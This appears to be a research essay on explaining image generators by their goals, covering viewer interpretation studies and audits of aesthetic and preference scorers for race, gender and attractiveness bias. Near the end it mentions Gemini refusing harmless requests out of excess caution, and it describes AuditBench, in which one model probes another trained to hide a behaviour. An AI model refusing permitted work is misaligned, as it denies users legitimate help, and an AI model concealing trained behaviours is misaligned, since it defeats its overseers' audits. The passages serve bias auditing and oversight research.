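Real writing about art is often vague too. For a fourth study, Turpin and colleagues collected 30 sentences from sources such as exhibition descriptions and essays by art historians, choosing ones with typical features of art-world prose, such as abstract nouns and spatial metaphors that are hard to picture. Another 200 students rated these alongside randomly generated profound-sounding statements. Students who found the random statements profound strongly tended to find the art sentences profound too (a correlation of 0.69), while their ratings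 of the art sentences had almost no relation to their ratings of motivational quotations (0.03). This suggests that people respond to the art sentences and the random statements in a similar way, though it doesn't mean the art sentences are meaningless. Turpin and colleagues don't intend the result as a criticism of modern art. They see no problem with viewers creating a feeling of depth for themselves if that is the feeling the artist wants them to have.

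Merely believing that an artist was involved can have a similar effect. In *Perceived meaningfulness of semantically noncongruent stimuli*, Iosifyan (2024) told some people that artists had created the sentences they were about to read. Compared with people who were not told this, they found more meaning in odd sentences such as "Most cats see well at court" but not in ordinary ones such as "Most cats see well at night". Iosifyan found much the same with pictures of a lion in an office and a lion in a field. A card that describes an artistic aim might likewise lead visitors to find meaning in an image model's mistakes.

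Viewers also supply stories of their own. A researcher interviewed in PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork* (2023) says that the more people could develop a story about an artwork, the more they appreciated it, particularly if it was AI art. The researcher stresses that this is only a correlation, so it may be that people find it easier to make up a story about a picture they already like.

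Some explanations could make people think worse of a work. Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* reports that people find AI art harder to accept morally once they understand how it is made. In early 2025, more than 6,000 artists protested against a sale of AI works at Christie's because the models had been trained on copyrighted images without their creators' consent. A card saying that the model learned the golden light from other people's photographs might well be more accurate than one saying "it was aiming for warmth", and still reduce visitors' enjoyment.

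### Whose meaning the viewer recovers

The gallery's card also leaves out the person who wrote the prompt. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art*, describe a generated picture as the result of a chain of interpretations. Somebody has an intention and expresses it, perhaps indirectly, in a prompt. The model interprets the prompt by converting it into an internal representation, from which it makes a picture. A viewer then interprets the picture and arrives at a meaning, which may not be the one the prompter had in mind. Jiang and Chen define the quality of the whole exchange as

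quality = −distance(what the prompter meant, what the picture ends up standing for)

so that a perfect exchange scores zero and misunderstandings make the score negative.

On this account, the model contributes an interpretation but no intention. Suppose someone types "a lighthouse at dusk" with loneliness in mind, and a model tuned towards warm pictures returns a golden one. The statement "It was aiming for warmth" may describe the model's tendency correctly, but it will lead visitors further from what the prompter meant, which they would understand better by reading the prompt.

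Nobody can observe the prompter's intention directly, so Jiang and Chen estimate it. Their program, SemJudge, uses a model that handles both text and images to interpret the prompt and the picture, then compares the two interpretations. It links its claims to particular words in the prompt or areas of the picture so that readers can check them. However, the same model interprets both. If it misreads them in the same way, the score will stay high even though the prompter meant something else.

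Jiang and Chen report that SemJudge agrees with human judgements more closely than earlier evaluators do, and that in user studies it produced deeper and more insightful interpretations. But random titles can also create an impression of depth, so that impression is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct. Researchers also disagree about whether a program should attempt such interpretations. Jiang and Chen note that an earlier system, ArtCoT, treats them as a kind of hallucination to be suppressed.

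Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, argue that people bring two museum habits to generated media. They treat a work as evidence of the conditions that produced it, and they search it for lasting truths about being human. The second habit encourages over-interpretation. Even if a painter insists that a colour was unintentional, viewers feel entitled to find meaning in it. With the lighthouse picture, the first habit would lead a visitor to consider the training photographs and the scorer, and the second to think about safety and home. Saying "It was aiming for warmth" encourages both habits, because it sounds like a fact about how the picture was made and also invites visitors to see the golden light as an expression of feeling.

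Hullman and colleagues also see the search for an author as an attempt to settle on a definitive interpretation. This suggests a possible drawback of the card, since a visitor who saw loneliness in the lighthouse might give up that interpretation after reading that the system's goal was warmth. Critics who only postulate an author for a generated work don't face this problem.

In one example, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter was able to check a false statement of his own intentions. A user had ChatGPT explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he had written his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The explanation referred to his fascination with deep connections between seemingly unrelated fields. Hofstadter found such sentences noble-sounding at first but vague on a closer look, and he described his real reasons. Readers who had only ChatGPT's version might easily have believed it. When a card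 states the intention behind a generated picture of a lighthouse, nobody can correct it from memory, and the model's own account may not match how it made the picture. Visitors can test the card only by using it to predict other pictures.

### A true statement against a false one

An experiment with three groups of viewers could separate the benefit of having a statement of intention from the benefit of having a true one. One group would see the pictures without a statement, one would get a statement based on the system's measured goal, and one would get an equally fluent but false statement. The researchers would tell all three groups that a machine had made the pictures, so the AI label could not explain any differences.

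The false statement has to fit the pictures on display, or viewers will notice the mismatch. The researchers could use two generators, one that measurably favours warm colours and another that favours drama. They would select pictures of golden lighthouses under towering clouds from both, so that "it aims for warmth" and "it aims for drama" fit either set. Each statement would be true of one generator and false of the other, so differences in style or length between the statements could not explain the results.

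Viewers would first rate how much they enjoyed the pictures and how well they thought they understood them. They would then predict further works made under new conditions where the two goals lead to different pictures. As in the earlier example, suppose that without gold the generator that favours warmth chooses rust 60% of the time and grey and blue 20% each. The table compares how viewers would score on average with the score of someone who gives each of the three palettes an equal chance. The forecasts are illustrative and assume that viewers who read about drama expect stormy blue skies.

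| Statement | Forecast for rust, grey and blue | Average score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | One third each | 0 |
| "It aims for warmth" (true) | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.148 |
| "It aims for drama" (false) | 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.291 |

Viewers without a statement may do better than this, because some will work out the taste for warmth from the pictures. The true statement is useful for prediction only if viewers who read it do better than those who don't.

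Turpin and colleagues' results suggest that both statements might increase enjoyment and the feeling of understanding by about the same amount, while only the true one improves the predictions. Guo and colleagues would then be right that explanations help audiences, but the benefit would not depend on the explanations being correct. If viewers enjoyed the pictures more with the true statement than with the false one, its truth would matter to their experience as well. This could happen if the true statement led them to notice details such as a lit window that the generator had added to a grey scene. If neither statement improved the predictions, the goal might still be real, but knowing it would not help an ordinary viewer anticipate the system's work.

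The experiment would need about 85 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 between two separate groups at the usual 5% threshold. The difference between the effects of a true and a false statement could easily be smaller. If it were 0.2, the experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,200 in all.

The researchers could also show viewers the further works after they had made their predictions and ask them to rate their enjoyment again. Viewers have little chance to discover that the card is wrong from a single picture of a lighthouse. If they expected drama and then see a series of quiet, rust-coloured evenings, they may stop believing the card, and may also lose whatever enjoyment came from believing it.

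## Whether explaining a model by its goals helps to find bias

In *Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong*, Guo and colleagues suggest that explaining a generator's output could also expose subtle biases. Their example is style-transfer apps, which redraw a photograph in the style of a painter or period. Several lightened Black faces or changed them in other noticeable ways, but left white faces unchanged.

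Guo and colleagues are unsure how much this bias matters. Lightening a face in a portrait does less harm than wrongly predicting that someone will commit another crime or default on a loan. Some people might also argue that a taste for light skin is no more troubling than a taste for vanilla ice cream. But Guo and colleagues would want to reduce the bias if it entrenched stereotypes, marginalised some cultures further or made people's aesthetic experiences less diverse.

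*Biases in Generative Art* (2020) describes a similar case in more detail. An app called GoART converted *Black Matriarch*, a painting by the folk artist Clementine Hunter, into an "Expressionist" picture and tinted the woman's face red. In a "Byzantine" version, the face turned blue. The app changed the pale face of a Renaissance sculpture much less. One explanation is that the app treats dark skin as something to correct. Another is that it recolours anything dark, in which case it would do the same to a black coat or a wooden door. The two explanations would require different fixes, and one painting and one sculpture aren't enough evidence to choose between them.

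To explain such outputs by a goal, an auditor can examine the scorer that developers used to train the system or try to infer the goal from the outputs alone.

### One scorer and 1.2 billion pictures

Because developers use scorers to filter training pictures, tune models and choose among drafts, a bias in one scorer can spread to many generators. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. They began with about 1.2 billion captioned pictures that LAION had selected with it, and looked at the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. For words that refer to groups of people, they computed

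PMI = log[P(word in caption and score ≥ 6.5) / (P(word in caption) × P(score ≥ 6.5))]

This measure is zero if pictures with the word in their captions score at least 6.5 as often as pictures in general, and positive if they do so more often. Of all the words tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest value. Captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ people were less common among the high-scoring pictures than expected by chance. Among the captions of those high-scoring pictures, 15,706 mentioned women, 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

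Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. No African, Oceanian, Egyptian or Islamic work did. Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", a way of judging art by white, western tastes. But only one of the museum's 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5, and none of its armour or musical instruments did. A preference for flat, realistic pictures therefore seems to predict the scores better than a preference for western art. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that flatness may be part of the explanation. Filtering with this scorer would remove most African sculpture under either explanation.

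The results for a third collection, 81,444 mostly modern Western works from the website WikiArt, also suggest a preference for realism. Of the 214 Paris street scenes by Édouard Cortès, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with only one of 762 works by Picasso.

Taylor and colleagues also investigated how the scorer came to be this way. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone and chose its design and mix of training data partly by his own taste. About 60% of its 428,632 training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. The rest were pictures of logos, rated by 18 volunteers. Voters in each photography contest compared pictures on a set theme, and pictures in contests on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A scorer trained on the average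 scores could therefore have learned to mark down gloomy pictures, even though the voters were only comparing them with other gloomy ones.

This history weakens the comparison with liking vanilla ice cream, which doesn't remove other flavours from the shop. Developers have used this scorer to decide which pictures image models learn from.

When Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion with the scorer, its pictures of animals changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. An auditor who relied on Taylor and colleagues' conclusion that the scorer comes closer to measuring photorealism than beauty would have expected more photographic pictures. The scorer may rate such drawings highly because of the AI-generated pictures in its training data. Those pictures account for the 176,000 ratings that Black and colleagues mention, and the highest-rated ones were mostly artworks.

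### Raising the score changes who appears

A scorer can also have effects that are hard to notice from its ratings of existing pictures. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when a program pushes its score up. They used generators that turn random noise ε and a prompt p into a picture G(ε, p) in a single step. Leaving the generator itself unchanged, they adjusted the noise repeatedly:

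new ε = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)]

Here R is the score, η is the size of each adjustment, and K is a term that regularises the noise. Setting λ to 1 raises the score, and setting it to −1 lowers it.

In one experiment, the prompts described people doing ordinary things such as holding a phone. Raising PickScore, a score learned from people's choices between AI-generated pictures, had the largest effect. It increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

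In another experiment, the prompts mentioned only an occupation, as in "a photo of a doctor". The researchers searched for starting noise that produced a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman, then raised the image's score. With HPS, a scorer from the same series as the one used to tune DanceFlux, 89.2% of the people who were not White at the start became White. With ImageReward, another preference scorer, 76.1% did, and with CLIP, 36.2% did. People who were White at the start nearly always stayed White.

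Image models often show White people by default, so any disturbance of specially chosen noise might produce this result by bringing the default back. The runs that lowered the score are some evidence against this. They disturbed the noise too, but people who were not White mostly stayed that way, and with HPS and ImageReward more people became Black. The researchers also classified race with CLIP, the network on which several of the scorers are built. That could have distorted the percentages, though ImageReward uses a different network and showed much the same effect.

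Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so they weren't simply matching White faces to flattering words. Scores for men and women in different occupations tended to follow employment statistics. Most exceptions favoured men, who scored higher than women in some jobs held mostly by women.

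### Attractive faces and altered skin

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced another bias to the people who supply the ratings. They asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Among the real faces, which should be equally realistic, people tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked them to judge image fidelity. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference, although the evidence for that difference is modest (p = 0.028).

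The researchers then edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", making 16,000 pictures. For four of the five preference scorers they tested, all except ImageReward, "attractive" was the attribute most closely correlated with the score. Editing may have made some faces look more natural than others, so they also tested HPSv3 on real photographs. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two collections, compared with 0.52 for the edited portraits.

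Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, disputes the usual reading of such results, at least for skin tone. An audit that compares a picture of a dark-skinned person with one of a light-skinned person also compares their lighting, pose and background. Xu took 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated ones, and lightened or darkened the skin in each picture in several steps, changing nothing else.

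Suppose the original face scores 5.0. If the lighter and darker versions both score 4.9, the scorer penalises change in either direction. If the darker version scores 5.1 and the lighter one 4.8, it favours darker skin. On generated faces, the LAION predictor's scores looked like the second case. On real faces, they looked much more like the first, with a small remaining tendency to favour lighter skin. Xu calls the pattern on real faces a fidelity preference, because the unaltered picture scores at or near the top.

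To check whether the penalty was specific to skin, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The LAION predictor and PickScore penalised this about as much as the change to skin. But "fidelity" doesn't describe every scorer. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures, ImageReward gave higher scores when Xu shifted all the colours, and none of the changes had much effect on HPSv2's scores.

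### Whether the audits agree

Three of the audits tested some of the same scorers, though not always the same versions. Xu also simulated choosing the best of four drafts and measured how many degrees the choice shifted skin tone on a standard scale. Negative numbers mean darker skin, and 26 degrees is about one step on dermatologists' six-step scale.

| Scorer | People who became White as the score rose (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | Correlation with edits for attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) | Shift in skin tone, generated faces (Xu) | Shift in skin tone, real faces (Xu) |
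|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 0.68 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 0.30 | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |
| PickScore | Smaller effect on race, no figure given | 0.64 | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| LAION predictor | No figure given | No clear pattern | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |

The ImageReward results seem to conflict most. Raising its score turned most of the people in the images White, yet ImageReward showed no clear preference for lighter skin. Both results can be true if ImageReward responds to features that correlate with perceived race, such as hair and face shape, rather than to skin tone alone. Xu makes a similar point and says that the skin-tone results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, who had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race because lighting affects it so much.

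The results for gender are easier to reconcile. Taylor and colleagues found that captions mentioning women were especially common among the LAION predictor's high-scoring pictures. Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the facial attributes that raised its score, but those attributes included earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache, all of which are more common on women's faces. CLIP's scores, by contrast, fell with heavy make-up and lipstick and rose as the face became more male. When Abdel Magid and colleagues raised CLIP's score, 26% of the women became men.

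Xu's warning about generated faces still applies to some of the other evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the scores only of generated pictures, so their results show what these scorers do to such pictures, which is what matters when developers use them for tuning, but not how the scorers would treat photographs of real people. The bias towards attractive faces is better supported on this point because Mannering and colleagues also found it in real photographs, though attractive people may also have posed for better ones.

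Xu sees the fidelity result as support for Taylor and colleagues' claim that the LAION predictor measures photorealism. The two findings are compatible, but a preference for unaltered pictures doesn't explain why Cortès scored higher than Picasso, because nobody had altered either painter's work. It also doesn't predict what a generator tuned with the scorer will draw, because a new picture has no original to compare it with.

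The four audits therefore don't support attributing a single goal, such as "beauty" or "whiteness", to all scorers. A more accurate account would name the scorer, its version, and the feature it rewards.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Many companies don't reveal which scorer they used. If an auditor has both the base model and the tuned one, the formula for ideal reward tuning can be turned round to estimate how the scorer rated one kind of picture x relative to another kind y:

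r(x) − r(y) = b × (log[p(x) / p_base(x)] − log[p(y) / p_base(y)])

As before, p is the tuned model's probability and b is the price of departing from the base model. Suppose the base model shows women in 40% of its pictures of doctors, and the tuned model shows them in 20%. The share of men has risen from 60% to 80%, so the tuned model behaves as if the scorer gave pictures of men an advantage of

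b × (log[0.80 / 0.60] − log[0.20 / 0.40]) = 0.98b

If b is 0.5, this is about half a point.

The calculation measures the size of the bias, not its cause. The scorer may give men higher scores, or it may reward suits and ties, which the base model draws mostly on men. The auditor could find out by asking both models for women in suits and men in T-shirts. If the suits explain the shift, tuning should make the women in suits more common and the men in T-shirts less common.

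Other information is lost altogether, because adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change the tuned model's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) deals with this kind of ambiguity by using a convention, such as fixing the reward of one reference action. That makes the answer unique, but we still can't tell from it how the scorer rated the reference action.

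Researchers can test this kind of inference on a model they have trained towards a known objective. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes such a test for language models. The researchers trained a reward model on comments labelled as toxic or not, then used it to tune a language model. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to the tuned model's outputs and compared the recovered reward function with the original. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial image generator whose scorer is secret, so a method should pass the test on known objectives before anyone relies on it.

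*AuditBench* (2026) sets a broader task, in which one language model investigates another that developers trained to have a hidden behaviour. The investigator is Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of its tools only change how it prompts or samples from the other model. For instance, it can have the other model write the user's side of a conversation, which may reveal knowledge that model learned to hide when answering as the assistant. Other tools read or modify the other model's activations. After 25,000 tokens of investigation, the investigator must narrow its findings to ten predictions about the hidden behaviour.

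These methods would also suit image generators, with some changes. An auditor could request thousands of pictures, look for regularities and propose explanations such as "it makes everyone look younger". The auditor should then test each explanation on new prompts.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Sometimes the company itself reveals the aim. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and it added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Critics accused Gemini of racism against white people, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people.

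Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. Raghavan explained that the tuning had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

A goal of adding variety to every group explains the pictures well, because a system with that goal will make its most obvious mistakes when a request implies a particular kind of person without saying so, as "Founding Fathers" does. The critics' explanation, that the system avoided showing white people, also fits these examples. The two explanations lead to different predictions for historical groups that included no white people, such as the court of a Ming emperor, because only a system that adds variety would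 put white people there.

Gemini also refused some harmless requests entirely, which the aim of variety doesn't explain. Raghavan attributes these refusals to the model having become far more cautious than Google intended. An auditor who tried to explain both problems by a single goal would probably have been wrong about at least one of them.

This explanation relies on Google's aim. Nobody has to suppose that the model wanted variety, so it is a design-stance explanation. It is also incomplete, because Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the model's weights or added words to users' prompts. Google could remove added words immediately, but a change to the weights would require more training.

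### Counting and editing without a goal

Auditors can find many biases without attributing goals to a model, by generating many pictures and counting what appears in them. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) did this with four generations of Stable Diffusion. It used each model to generate 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations, 8,000 in total, and compared them with American employment statistics. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures, and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. On average, the share of women was between 20 and 46 percentage points lower than in the real workforce. Newer models were not consistently better. Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both an older and a newer version, though these differences were small.

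An audit like this can also cover closed systems, since it needs only their outputs. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) collected 51,300 pictures from 27 systems released between 2022 and 2026. The prompts combined 14 terms for ethnicity or nationality with two sexes and eight occupations, from doctor to construction worker. Other prompts left out one of these terms to show what kind of person each system produces by default.

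Counting gives an auditor firm evidence of an imbalance without relying on any theory about the system. But an imbalance relative to the workforce may come from the training photographs rather than from the developers or their scorer.

Counting at each stage helps to locate the cause of a bias. Suppose men appear in 60% of the training pictures of doctors, 61% of the base model's, 85% of the tuned model's and 85% of the finished product's. The increase then comes from tuning. If the tuned model's figure were 62% and the product's 85%, the auditor should examine the hidden instructions and the selection of drafts. An auditor can do all this without attributing a goal to the model, though an outsider usually can't get the figures for the earlier stages.

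Another approach is to change the features inside a model that produce the imbalance, as in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If researchers find a feature that makes doctors in the model's pictures look male, they can weaken it and check whether the share of women rises. They can do this without knowing whether the feature came from the photographs or from a scorer, but they need to decide when the change should apply. A model that weakened this feature for every prompt might also put women among the Founding Fathers, repeating Google's mistake.

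### Choosing what to change

Explaining a model by its goals is most useful when counting has revealed an imbalance and someone has to decide how to correct it. Suppose a company finds that its image generator makes everyone look like a fashion model. It could add more varied faces to the training pictures, but if the scorer used in tuning rewards attractive faces, the next round of tuning would probably undo much of the benefit. Correcting the scorer, or the ratings it was trained on, would work better.

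*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces biases from people's preferences to the scorer and then to a tuned video generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that the paper found gender and racial preferences in the ratings behind HPS and PickScore. The bias was therefore present before anyone trained a generator with these scorers.

Mannering and colleagues' results suggest that changing raters' instructions might be one way to reduce the bias towards attractive faces, since people favoured these faces less when they judged fidelity. ImageReward's instructions to raters emphasised fidelity and matching the prompt, and its scores depended less on attractiveness than those of the other preference scorers. That comparison is only suggestive, because the scorers differ in other ways too.

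The other place is the score itself. Mannering and colleagues adjusted it with

new score = old score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

where they chose β₀ and β₁ to make the new score depend as little as possible on attractiveness while staying close to the old one. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction requires a number for how attractive each face is, which came from another network trained on labelled photographs of celebrities. If those labels treated youth as attractive, the correction would penalise young faces as well. Mannering and colleagues also want attractiveness to keep counting when the prompt asks for it, so a complete system would need to recognise such prompts.

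Identifying what a scorer rewards can also lead an auditor to problems that nobody had thought to count. Counting men and women in pictures of doctors will not reveal that a generator struggles to draw unattractive people, but an auditor who knows that its scorer rewards attractive faces has an obvious reason to test for this. Mannering and colleagues did so with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", adjusting the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the score made the pictures match the prompt less well, although the scorer is supposed to reward pictures for matching their prompts.

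Relying on a goal in this way can do harm when the goal is wrong. Suppose an auditor tested the LAION predictor only on Xu's generated faces and concluded that it favours dark skin. On Xu's measure of direction, where negative numbers favour darker skin, the result for those faces was −0.211. An engineer might try to cancel this bias by adjusting every score by 0.211 in favour of lighter skin. But for real faces the result was +0.032, which already slightly favours lighter skin. If the correction simply added to this, the bias would rise to +0.243, more than seven times its original size. A company that used the corrected predictor to filter photographs would then remove more pictures of dark-skinned people than before.
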